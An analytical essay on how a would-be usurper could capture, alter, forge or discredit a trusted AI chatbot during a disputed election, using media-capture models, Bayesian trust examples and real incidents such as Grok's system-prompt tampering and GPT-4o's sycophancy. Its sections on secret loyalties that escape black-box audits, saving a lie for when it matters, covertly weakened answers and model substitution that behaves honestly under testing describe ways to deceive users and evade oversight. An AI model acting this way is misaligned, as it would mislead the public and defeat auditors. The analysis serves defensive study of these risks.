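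Ignoring the respectable press turned out to be a mistake. *El Comercio* owned Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers and the only channel Montesinos hadn't bribed. In September 2000, an opposition congressman showed reporters a video of Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Channel N played it repeatedly. Activists set up large screens in the streets for people without cable, and soon the bribed channels showed it too. Fujimori later fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

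Channel N's good name may explain only part of the video's effect. Independent newspapers had printed accusations of corruption before, and Montesinos had cast doubt on them with denials and accusations of his own. The video was different because people could see the bribe for themselves. Even then, exposure might not have been enough. President Leonid Kuchma of Ukraine survived the release of similar recordings the same year, despite large protests. In Peru, the economy was weak, and Fujimori's re-election a few months earlier had been so blatantly rigged that people had already protested.

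Montesinos had to choose between channels that people watched and a newspaper that people respected. For the president in the election story, one AI might be both widely used and respected. That should make it worth more to him than any single outlet was to Montesinos, although this is an inference from television to a very different technology.

### Why more outlets cost more to silence

Besley and Prat (2006) use a simple model in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* to explain what it costs a government to capture the media. In the model, a government has done something wrong, and several news outlets have proof. The government can pay each outlet to keep quiet. Outlets that publish the story share its audience, and voters remove the government if even one outlet publishes.

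Suppose a government wants to keep five outlets from publishing a story whose audience is worth $1 million. If all five publish, each makes $200,000. But an outlet that expects the other four to keep quiet could publish alone and make the full $1 million, so the government has to offer each of the five $1 million to stay silent.

The government also loses part of every bribe because it has to hide the payment or disguise it as a favourable regulation. If half of the money is lost this way, each outlet costs the government $2 million. In general, silencing all the outlets costs n × τ × a, where n is the number of outlets, τ is the amount the government must spend to deliver one dollar's worth of benefit, and a is the value of the audience. The government pays if this is less than r, the value to it of staying in office. If r is $11 million, the government will buy all the outlets when there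 are five, for $10 million, but none when there are six, because six would cost $12 million.

One of Besley and Prat's extensions applies directly to sources with a good reputation. In it, outlets choose how much to spend on investigation, and some become much better at it than others. The government then captures only the good ones, because by the time the weaker outlets have the story, too many know about it for the government to buy them all. An outlet is therefore worth capturing because it is good at finding out the truth.

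Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for 12.4 years on average, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Where a few newspapers dominated the market, the average was 10.8 years, compared with 5.3. This fits their model, but they note that it doesn't show that media ownership is the cause.

For AI, the obvious lesson is that several independent, widely used chatbots are harder to capture than one. Two chatbots that run on the same underlying model might count as only one, because someone who tampered with the model would change both. There are also reasons to think the model flatters the defence that numbers provide:

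- It assumes that the media can hide real news but can't invent any. The captured AI in the election story invents irregularities in three districts. It doesn't need every other AI to stay silent, as long as the people who matter don't check with one.
- It assumes that one honest outlet is enough to inform every voter. That took street screens in Peru, and many people won't ask an AI that they associate with the other party.
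- It sets the price at what an owner would lose by keeping quiet. The president's ally might get in through an engineer or a stolen password, and that could be far cheaper than buying the company's cooperation.

### How much belief an honest name adds

Suppose the president claims that investigators have found serious fraud, and a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that this is true. She asks the AI. An honest AI endorses 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, while a captured AI always endorses the president's claim. The voter thinks the AI is honest with probability h.

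If the claim is true, the chance that the AI endorses it is 0.95h + (1 − h). If the claim is false, the chance is 0.05h + (1 − h). Bayes' rule then gives her belief after the AI endorses the claim:

belief = 0.20 × [0.95h + (1 − h)] / (0.20 × [0.95h + (1 − h)] + 0.80 × [0.05h + (1 − h)])

Here are the steps for three levels of trust:

| Trust in the AI's honesty (h) | Chance it endorses a true claim | Chance it endorses a false claim | Belief after the endorsement |
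|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.931 + 0.02 = 0.951 | 0.049 + 0.02 = 0.069 | 0.1902 / (0.1902 + 0.0552) ≈ 0.78 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 + 0.20 = 0.96 | 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24 | 0.192 / (0.192 + 0.192) = 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.475 + 0.50 = 0.975 | 0.025 + 0.50 = 0.525 | 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.42) ≈ 0.32 |

If the voter were sure that the AI belonged to the president, its endorsement would leave her at 0.20, where she started, just as his spokesman's would. In this example, an endorsement from an AI she trusts almost completely raises her to 0.78. The president knows that the AI is lying in both cases, so he gains only because the voter doesn't know.

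Modest doubts remove much of that gain. When trust falls from 0.98 to 0.80, the voter still thinks the AI is probably honest, but her belief in the fraud falls from 0.78 to 0.50. The third column shows why. An honest AI rarely endorses a false claim, so even if capture is unlikely, it accounts for a large share of the false endorsements she might see.

The effect on what people do may be more sudden. Suppose the police chief starts from the same 0.20 and will enforce the decree only if he thinks the fraud is more likely than not. With trust of 0.81 he enforces it, and with trust of 0.79 he doesn't. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) found something similar in a more general model in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*. In that model, someone commissions a study to persuade an audience and influences the report with some probability. A rise in that probability can make the persuader's payoff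 drop abruptly.

The formula also gives the president a reason to stop the AI from contradicting him. If the AI rejects his claim, the voter's belief in it falls to about 0.01 whether her trust in the AI was 0.98 or 0.50, because a captured AI would never have rejected it. This result is too simple for real life, where the president's supporters would suspect that his opponents had captured the AI. But it does suggest that even an AI people only half trust could do him a lot of harm by rejecting his claim.

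Real voters don't apply Bayes' rule, so the calculation shows only how much a trusted source could sway a careful person. Less careful people might not lower their trust at all when the AI supports something unlikely.

### Telling the truth until one lie is worth it

A careful voter should trust the AI a little less each time it endorses something improbable. In the example, one endorsement lowers her trust from 0.98 to 0.92, even though no one has caught the AI in a lie. If it then endorses a second, unrelated claim that she also put at 0.20, her belief in that claim rises only to 0.65, and her belief in a third such claim rises only to 0.43. A usurper who captures a trusted AI can therefore use it to tell a few convincing lies at most, and he does best to save them for when they matter.

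The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who relies on a source without knowing whether it is a friend or an enemy, and who can judge only by its record. A friend tells the truth. An enemy also has a reason to tell the truth on small matters, because each accurate report makes the listener more confident that the source is a friend, and a confident listener will believe a bigger lie later. When the stakes are high enough, the enemy lies and loses its credibility with that one lie, which Sobel calls cashing in on a reputation.

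Spies work in a similar way. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how governments exploit intelligence sources over time, note that in such models, building trust typically comes before exploitation. Axelrod (1979), in *The rational timing of surprise*, asked when a government should use a double agent or a cracked code, since using it risks exposing it. Sometimes the government should wait for a more important event. By the same reasoning, someone who had taken control of an AI a year before an election might leave its answers alone until election week, so users would see only good answers until then.

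The president has one advantage over Sobel's enemy, which has to earn its reputation by giving useful information to someone it wants to harm. The president's ally takes over a reputation that the company has already earned.

Fear of losing their reputation normally keeps sources honest. A company that sells access to an AI might expect millions of customers to leave if it lied to them, so almost no single lie would be worth telling. The president loses very little by ruining the chatbot's reputation. If the seizure succeeds, he has the army, the courts and probably the broadcasters, and he can manage without people's trust in a chatbot. If it fails, he may be in prison, where that trust is no use to him. Exposure therefore deters him only if it could come soon enough to stop the seizure.

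This argument is weaker for slow seizures of power. Davidson describes Venezuela, where a leader took over the courts and the legislature over many years while his opponents fought back. A leader like that needs people to believe him repeatedly, so he has more reason to protect the AI's reputation and less to gain from a single lie. The company, or whoever runs it, also has more to lose than an outsider who broke in. A captured AI is therefore most useful to an outsider who needs to succeed only once, within a few days.

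### When an honest voice adds little

Some people can seize power without persuading anyone. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from stepping in. Davidson thinks a tenth of an automated army would be enough if those machines were secretly loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

This objection is weaker than it looks when the soldiers are human. A few battalions can't defeat a whole army. They succeed because the other units stand aside, which Singh says they do because they think the coup has already won. So even a coup that looks like plain force depends on what people believe, and a trusted voice could help shape those beliefs. Force also doesn't guarantee that a country will function afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back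 power because so many parts of society were unhappy with it. Only an automated army would remove most of this dependence on people.

An endorsement also does little to make people believe a claim they can check for themselves. Suppose a poll worker watched the count in her own district and thinks the president's story about it has a 0.01 chance of being true. If her trust in the AI starts at 0.98 and it endorses the story, her belief in the story rises only to 0.12. Her trust in the AI falls much further, to 0.74, and she will probably tell people why, so lying to her does the president far more harm than good.

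Someone seizing power would do better to have the AI lie about things that few people can check in time, such as what investigators found in a distant district, whether an emergency law covers the ballot papers, or what the other police chiefs have decided to do. These are also the questions on which an official in a hurry most needs to rely on someone else's word.

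## Could a trusted AI be altered without its users noticing?

In the election story, the president's ally takes control of the AI's answers a week before the vote, and nobody finds out before the police chief enforces the decree. Nobody is known to have done this to a real chatbot. But AI companies have often changed how their chatbots behave, sometimes by accident and sometimes without telling anyone, and those cases give some idea of how long people take to notice.

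### Instructions and training

A chatbot's answers depend partly on its system prompt, the instructions that the company puts before every conversation. An employee with the right access can edit them in minutes, and the new version applies to everyone who uses the chatbot.

Retraining changes the model itself and takes much longer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. Engineers train an existing model on examples of ideal answers, then score the answers it writes and train it to write more like the high-scoring ones. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. Before releasing the new model to everyone, the company runs tests on it, has experienced staff talk to it, and lets a small number of users try it.

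OpenAI used both methods in April 2025 to undo a bad update. It edited the system prompt late on a Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours even though that model was already finished.

Retraining a model leaves more evidence inside a company than adding an instruction does, because it produces training data, scores and test results that several people see. Adding an instruction may involve only one person, but anyone who reads the instruction can see what it is for. In February 2025, users of X found that the system prompt for Grok told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could read this because xAI, which makes Grok, left the prompt open to the public. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that the company removed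 it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). If someone had trained the same habit into the model instead, users could not have found it by reading the prompt.

That instruction told Grok which sources to leave out but didn't ask it to lie. In the election story, an AI that ignored every report clearing the electoral commission could sincerely answer that it knew of none. *Truthful AI* would call such an AI honest but deluded.

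### Who could make the change

Forethought thinks executives at a leading AI company are the people most likely to give a model a secret loyalty, though someone could also do it for a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary. Forethought is mainly worried about systems far more capable than today's chatbots, but much the same people could alter a chatbot. The last column of this table is an estimate based on OpenAI's description of its review process and the incidents at xAI.

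| Who wants the change | What they need | Who else has to help or keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| The company's leaders | Staff who will carry out the order | One engineer for a new instruction; for retraining, also the people who prepare the data and read the test results |
| An employee | Permission to edit the instructions, or a way around the review | Perhaps nobody for a new instruction; probably several colleagues for retraining |
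| A government | A legal power over the company, or a threat that it takes seriously | At least one executive and one engineer, plus any lawyers they consult |
| An outside intruder | A way into the company's systems | Nobody, but the security staff have to miss the break-in |

The number of people matters because any of them could expose the change. If each person who knows about it has a 5% chance of revealing it within a week, the chance that it stays secret for that week is 95% with one person, 77% with five, and 36% with twenty. The 5% is invented, and people in a real plot would influence one another, but the example shows why a change that one person can make is much safer for a usurper than one that takes a whole department.

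An employee acting alone has the fewest people to worry about but has to get past the company's review, while a leader can order the change. When a journalist asked Grok in May 2025 whether the "rogue employee" behind a recent change was Musk himself, it replied that Musk wouldn't need to sneak around. That reasoning is sound, though a chatbot's account of its own company isn't evidence of what happened there.

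Staff might also go along with a change because it looks reasonable. Babuschkin said that the employee behind the February instruction thought it would help. If an executive told engineers that the AI should stop calling the election settled until the courts had finished, many might see it as ordinary caution. They would not think they had a secret to reveal, so the calculation above would overstate the danger to the executive.

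A government that wants to secretly alter a company's AI has to work through people who didn't choose to join its plot. An executive could refuse, and an engineer could resign or call a newspaper. The government might be able to forbid them to speak, but it would have much less power over a company whose staff and computers were in another country.

Outsiders can sometimes influence a chatbot without breaking into its systems. In a prompt injection, they plant text that the model treats as instructions. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports an episode from August in which Grok made false accusations against Musk and blamed them on prompt injection. Such an attack normally affects only conversations in which the model reads the planted text, so it could embarrass a company but wouldn't give the president's ally control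 over what the AI tells every police chief.

### Three changes that people noticed within days

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the instructions for Grok's account on X. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics, such as business software. Users and journalists shared screenshots. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* says the episode lasted several hours.

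xAI explained itself the next day in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* prints in full. The company called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It admitted that whoever made the change had got around its review process, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed it. xAI promised stricter checks, a monitoring team on duty around the clock and public access to Grok's instructions. It didn't name the person responsible or explain how they had avoided the review.

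This is the closest known case to the election story, since someone secretly changed what a widely used AI said about politics. The attempt was very clumsy, and people noticed because Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations and its replies on X were public. If Grok had given the same answer only to people who asked about South Africa, each would have seen a relevant and sometimes well-argued reply, and in a private chat nobody else would have seen it.

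Two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI released an update to Grok that accidentally restored old instructions, including ones to reflect the tone of the posts it was replying to and not to be afraid of offending people. Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company saw the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company took the chatbot offline. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) quotes a statement from that day in which xAI said that X's millions of users helped it identify problems quickly.

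Finding the cause was harder, and xAI's engineers had to experiment with the instructions to work out which lines were responsible. It was harder still for outsiders, because xAI had also edited Grok's public instructions the weekend before. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* points out that the company might have made private changes too, and that Grok can answer the same question differently each time, so it's hard to trace any one reply to a particular edit. Comparing new answers with old ones did help. NBC News found that before the update, Grok had criticised the same "antisemitic myths" about Jewish control of Hollywood that it repeated afterwards.

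OpenAI released a retrained version of ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it started to withdraw the update the next day. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

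According to OpenAI, nobody intended this. Several changes had each looked like an improvement, but together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in the company's tests, and the first users to try it seemed to like it. A few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company had no pre-launch test for flattery, and it used its deception tests mainly to track progress, so a bad result wouldn't necessarily have stopped a release.

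In this case, the public noticed a large change within a few days, even though OpenAI hadn't announced it in advance. But the extra people and tests involved in retraining didn't stop the change, because none of the tests measured flattery. OpenAI has since promised to treat such problems as reasons to delay a launch, but a test for flattery wouldn't measure whether the model answers truthfully about a particular president's emergency decree.

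### Smaller changes that lasted for weeks

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, its tool for programmers, because some users were waiting too long for answers. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic didn't reverse the change until 7 April.

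Two other problems overlapped with this one. A software bug introduced on 26 March lasted until 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to shorten the tool's answers, found that it made the code worse, and removed it on 20 April. Anthropic says it had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user reports, and that neither its staff's use of the tool nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

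Something similar had happened the year before. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse from time to time between August and early September. Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic didn't publish its explanation until 17 September.

In both cases, users suspected a problem long before anyone could identify it. Programmers are also unusually likely to notice one, because bad code often fails when they run it. A voter who asks what investigators found in a distant district gets no such warning. But a lawyer can check a definite claim such as "the courts have not finished their work" more easily than a programmer can confirm that a tool has become slightly worse.

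In June 2026, Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that detected requests about cutting-edge AI development and weakened the answers without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers objected within hours, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make it visible.

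The researchers knew about the safeguard because Anthropic had described it in the model's system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety, so we can't tell how long they would have taken to discover it from the answers alone. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the safeguard "secret sabotage". The case shows that a company can make its AI behave differently on one subject while people using it for other subjects see nothing unusual.

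In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it hid the safeguard so that it could release it sooner. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower. Anthropic wanted to stop rivals from misusing its model, but someone who wanted the AI to lie about an election would value the same advantages and, unlike Anthropic, wouldn't describe the change in a public document.

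Ordinary mistakes could also hide a change, especially during a crisis. DFRLab examined about 130,000 posts in a study of Grok during the Israel–Iran war of June 2025. It found that Grok kept changing its answer about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport. Arab News reports that Grok sometimes denied and confirmed the damage within the same minute.

### Secret loyalties and how auditors look for them

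The president's ally would not need to change anything during election week if the model already had a secret loyalty. Forethought compares such a model to a human spy. The loyalty would be trained into the model, so employees and users would have no suspicious instruction to find.

In April 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Developers could already train a model to deceive users, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The training also took a lot of technical work, and many people would have had a chance to notice it.

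Forethought expects secret loyalties to become easier to build into AI as AI systems take over the work of building new ones. A chief executive could then use AI systems in place of a team of engineers, so fewer people would be in a position to object. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to the next model they helped build, so a chatbot might have a loyalty that none of its current engineers knew about. More capable models could also be better at hiding it. Forethought isn't certain of this, since methods for finding secret loyalties should improve too.

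Researchers have started to test those methods. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes an exercise by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which some teams trained models to have hidden objectives and other teams, with varying access, tried to find them. Lamerton and Roger report that auditors could recover a hidden objective with tools that analyse a model's internal activity, but never by asking the model about it under realistic conditions. In their own study of narrow secret loyalties, auditors who could only converse with the model mostly missed the loyalty, while inspecting the training data revealed it.

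What auditors find depends heavily on what the company lets them see. Journalists, opposition parties and ordinary users can usually only talk to a chatbot. The people who can inspect its training data mostly work for the company, which works well against an outside intruder but badly if the chief executive is responsible. Forethought similarly notes that official auditors may not get enough access to use the best methods.

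These experiments may also make detection look easier than it would be in practice. Auditors in an exercise know that someone may have hidden something in the model, so they have a reason to keep looking. A company that expects to find nothing might stop after a few routine tests.

A secret loyalty mostly suits someone who can prepare long in advance. The president in the election story may not have known a year earlier that he would lose. A new instruction would be quicker for him and need fewer accomplices, but somebody would be more likely to find it.

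### Would anyone notice in time?

Every real case here was discovered, so we can't use them to estimate how many changes went unnoticed. They also differ from the election story because xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to fix the problem once they accepted that something was wrong. If a company's leaders had ordered the false answers, or a government had forced the company to give them, complaints from users wouldn't lead to a correction, and the company might insist that the AI was working properly.

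The president would also have trouble hiding the lie. The safeguard in Claude Fable 5 affected a tiny share of requests, mostly from specialists, but millions of people might ask about his decree during a disputed election, including constitutional lawyers and his opponents. Some of them would immediately recognise a false answer and post it online.

They could also test the AI. Suppose that an honest AI, which has few good sources so early on, answers wrongly a tenth of the time when asked whether investigators found irregularities in the three districts, while a captured AI always gives a false answer. Someone who asks only once can't tell which AI they are using. But a newspaper that asked a hundred times from different accounts would expect about ten false answers from the honest AI and a hundred from the captured one.

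Even a hundred false answers wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the AI, because it might be relying on one false news report that keeps appearing in its searches. The newspaper would need to compare the AI's answers with those of other AIs, check the sources and ask the company for an explanation. Meanwhile, the president would say that the AI was right and the newspaper was biased.

Noticing an alteration might take much longer than the police chief has. People noticed the two Grok episodes within hours, but OpenAI recognised the problem with ChatGPT about three days after starting the release, and Anthropic took more than a month to reverse the first change to Claude Code. People would probably notice a false answer about the text of the decree as quickly as they noticed the Grok episodes, because so many of them could check it. A false answer about what investigators had found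 in one district might go unnoticed for several days, and the chief could enforce the decree on the first day.

People may also keep using an AI after learning that someone has interfered with it. The queries that Wack and Warren collected date from early 2026, months after both the South Africa and "MechaHitler" episodes. They suggest that a scandal doesn't drive away all of a chatbot's users. But they can't show how many people had stopped asking Grok or believed it less, and some of those who asked may never have heard about either episode.

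## Could its name, or the official standard of truth, be captured while the model stays honest?

To change the AI's answers, the president's ally needs an accomplice at the company or a way into its computers. It may be easier for him to leave the AI alone and forge its answers. If the president already runs the government, he can also take the slower route of controlling whatever official body decides whether an AI is truthful. Either way, the company's model still answers honestly, so testing it won't reveal the problem.

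### Forged answers

The simplest way to forge a chatbot's answer is to open the chatbot in a web browser, edit the words on the page and take a screenshot, which anyone can do. AI tools can also draw convincing fakes. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* describes tests by the German newsroom CORRECTIV, which asked leading chatbots for false reports on subjects including coups and election fraud. ChatGPT produced most of what CORRECTIV asked for, including a picture of a fake article open in a browser window. In one case it refused to write the text but made the picture anyway. Meta AI produced only one fake. A chatbot's answer should be easier to imitate than these news pages because it is mostly plain text.

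Good evidence of forged chatbot answers is scarce. One possible case dates from 9 July 2025, the day after Grok praised Hitler. In a note preserved in Birdwatch Archive (2025), a collection of Community Notes, an anonymous volunteer wrote of a screenshot of a supposed Grok message that "Grok made wild statements yesterday but this one isn't one of them." This is one person's judgement. If the volunteer is right, the forgery was well timed, because people had just seen Grok write things that they would normally have dismissed as fake.

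Asking the real AI is an obvious defence against impersonation, but how well it works depends on what people ask. In June 2025, a fake post in Elon Musk's name circulated on X. Musk said it was fake, but Lead Stories (2025) reports that Grok had told a user the post "likely existed and was deleted". A month later, Grok made the opposite mistake about one of its own replies. It had answered a question about Musk and Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk, and the reply was later deleted. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* reports that Grok then told people that screenshots of the reply were fake.

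A chatbot usually can't look up what it told somebody else, so if asked whether a screenshot is genuine, it may just judge whether the words sound plausible. The police chief would do better to open the AI on his own phone and ask whether the decree is lawful. If the AI is honest, its answer will contradict the forgery within a minute. Forged screenshots therefore work best on people who don't ask the AI themselves. The president could also claim that genuine screenshots of the AI's answers are forgeries.

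### Counterfeit services and swapped models

A counterfeit app or website is more dangerous than a screenshot because it can answer follow-up questions. Criminals already copy popular AI services. In 2025, the security company Check Point described Facebook advertisements that led people to an imitation of Kling AI, a video generator, which gave them malware instead of a video. Kaspersky, another security company, found fake DeepSeek websites the same year. These criminals wanted access to people's computers, but someone with political aims could build a similar copy, connect it to an ordinary language model and instruct that model to defend the decree.

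Other services supply a working chatbot, but perhaps not the one they name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer customers' software access to well-known models. They found 17, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them.

The researchers audited three resellers, testing eight named models at each. Their main method was to fingerprint each model by sending it a fixed set of questions and measuring how close its answers were to those of models they already knew. Of the 24 services they tested this way, 11 failed. Two sold as GPT-5 gave answers closest to those of GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model. When the researchers tried the method on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged correctly labeled ones 3% of the time. At that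 rate, 24 correctly labeled services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is a poor explanation for 11 failures. A fingerprint still can't prove which model a reseller is using, or that the reseller meant to deceive anyone.

Ordinary users might not notice that a service has substituted a different model. One service sold as GPT-4o-mini seemed to be Qwen2.5-7B, a cheaper model. On difficult science questions, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen scored 42.9%. The gap was much wider in competition mathematics, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4% and Qwen scored 3.3%. A person who asked only about everyday subjects could use the wrong model for months.

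Resellers probably substitute models to save money, which gives them a reason to do it often. A usurper could limit substitution to questions about the election. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that substitute at random or supply the real model when they think someone is testing them. *API-TAIL* (2026) explains that even random, partial substitution is hard to detect because honest providers also change settings that affect how a model writes, so an auditor can't treat every difference as fraud. It proposes looking for individual answers that would be strange coming from the named model. An auditor who never asks about the decree would have no such answers to examine.

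Most researchers whose papers used shadow APIs worked in places such as China, where some companies don't offer their models. If the president blocked the official AI, people in his country might turn to resellers for the same reason, and his allies could own some of those resellers.

### What Doppelganger gained from other people's names

Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign, shows how someone can exploit a trusted name without compromising the organisation that earned it. EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, exposed the campaign in September 2022. Its operators had copied the look of at least 17 news outlets, including *Bild* and *The Guardian*, and put false stories on web addresses that closely resembled the real ones. They spread the links through fake social media accounts and advertisements. They later copied the French foreign ministry's website and announced an invented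 tax to pay for aid to Ukraine.

The campaign continued after it was exposed. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized 32 web addresses that it linked to Doppelganger, including one that imitated *The Washington Post*. But the campaign's persistence is weak evidence that it influenced people. The political scientist Thomas Rid, who examined leaked documents from one of the companies behind the campaign, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the company had exaggerated its success to those paying for the work.

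Doppelganger's operators had trouble reaching readers because few people come across a cloned newspaper unless they follow a link to it. Someone who cloned an AI would have the same trouble. The police chief already has the real app on his phone and has no reason to install another during a crisis unless the first stops working.

### Signing the real answers

Companies can make forgery harder by signing what their AI writes. Evans and colleagues suggest that a company's AI could sign its statements with a secret key while the company publishes a matching key for checking them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that software companies commonly do this so that customers know an update is genuine. For an AI's answer, it could work like this:

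1. The company creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key.
2. When the AI answers a question, the company's software turns the question, the answer and the time into a short code, or hash. If anyone changes a word, the hash changes too.
3. The software uses the private key and the hash to make a signature, which it attaches to the answer.
4. The police chief's phone calculates the hash again from the text it received, then uses the public key to check the signature. If someone has changed "unlawful" to "lawful", the check fails.

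The signature has to cover the question as well as the answer. Otherwise, the president's ally could ask whether the constitution is in force, get a signed "yes", and present it as the AI's answer about the decree. The signature should also cover the earlier conversation, because the ally could tell the AI to write a scene from a novel in which the decree is lawful and then share only the scene.

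Signatures would protect people only if their phones checked them automatically. Very few people click through to a chatbot's sources, so few would check a signature by hand. Everyone would also have to know that genuine answers came with a way to verify them. Otherwise a forged screenshot would raise no suspicion, since screenshots normally carry no signature.

A valid signature doesn't show that an answer is true. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) lists four conditions for relying on an AI's identity label. The label must arrive unchanged, come from its claimed author and belong to the system in question, and the person relying on it must trust that author. Signatures help with the first three conditions but not the fourth, because a company captured by the president's ally will sign his lies.

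Evans and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a company shows an official certifier an honest model but gives the public a different one. Users could check that the company runs the service and that a certifier approved one of its models, but they couldn't easily tell whether that model was answering them. The researchers knew of no general way to check this remotely without trusting some of the company's hardware or software. As a fallback, they propose occasional audits with severe penalties for cheating, but the president might complete the plan before the next audit.

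### How DigiNotar's certificates failed

Relying on a signature also requires knowing who owns the public key. On the web, organisations called certificate authorities sign certificates stating that a particular key belongs to a particular website. A browser trusts a list of these authorities and shows a connection as secure if one of them has signed the site's certificate.

In June 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and in July used its systems to issue a false certificate for Google. DigiNotar discovered the break-in later that month but didn't tell the public. Someone then used the certificate to pose as Google to people in Iran. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted about 300,000 internet addresses that had encountered the false certificate, more than 99% of them in Iran. Victims who typed Google's address correctly could still have seen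 the usual sign of a secure connection.

The deception lasted for weeks. It came to light in late August, when an Iranian user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, and the company went bankrupt in September.

The attacker probably wanted to read people's email, so the case doesn't show that anyone changed what Google's users saw. But whoever can pose as a website can also rewrite its pages, and the same method would work against an AI. It would also solve Doppelganger's problem, because people would reach the impostor through the address or app they normally use. Besides a false certificate, the attacker needed control over part of the network, which a sitting president could get more easily than a colonel.

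Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. A certificate authority sends each new certificate to several logs, which anyone can read and which only allow additions. Each log returns a signed receipt, and Chrome has rejected new certificates without such receipts since 2018. Google can watch the logs for certificates in its name and would probably learn of a false one within a day or so.

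A day could still be too long in the election story, and the logs help only if someone watches them. A government can also try to get around the logs. In 2019, mobile operators in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government certificate that would have let the state read their encrypted traffic. Google, Mozilla and Apple stopped that attempt by blocking the certificate in their browsers, but this required three foreign companies to act against a government.

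A usurper who can't imitate the AI can still block it. Myanmar's army cut internet connections on the morning of its coup in February 2021. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Those blocks had nothing to do with a coup, but they show that governments can quickly cut off a particular AI. If the real AI is blocked, the police chief can't use it to check a screenshot. But blocking it is risky for the president, because a chief whose AI stops working on the day of the decree may guess why.

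### Who judges whether an AI is truthful?

A usurper could abuse both of the official bodies that Evans and colleagues proposed. He could use the body that certifies AI systems to refuse approval to any AI that didn't share his views, and the researchers warn of a demand for "brainwashed" systems. He could also censor individual claims through the body that rules on disputed statements.

Suppose the president appoints an ally to the adjudicating body a year before the election. The body then rules that it is false to call the electoral commission independent, because parliament pays its staff. Few people notice such a minor ruling. In November, the AI reports that the commission has confirmed the count. The body cites its earlier ruling and declares the answer misleading. The AI hasn't changed, but the president can now point to an official finding that it is untruthful.

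The first ruling could also spread without anyone citing it. Suppose the body uses AI judges to handle thousands of complaints and chooses those that agree most often with its past decisions. A judge that repeats the mistake about the commission would score higher on that case than one that gets it right. The body then uses the chosen judges to approve new AI systems, which may help select the next judges. Evans and colleagues therefore want rulings to rest on outside evidence that anyone can bring back for review, and they think several evaluation bodies may be safer than one.

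They would also treat it as a warning sign if the rules forbade an opinion however carefully the AI qualified it. They would let an AI disagree with the official view as long as it said so clearly. In the election story, the AI could then tell the police chief that the official body considers the count doubtful but the courts found it sound, so he would at least know that there was a dispute.

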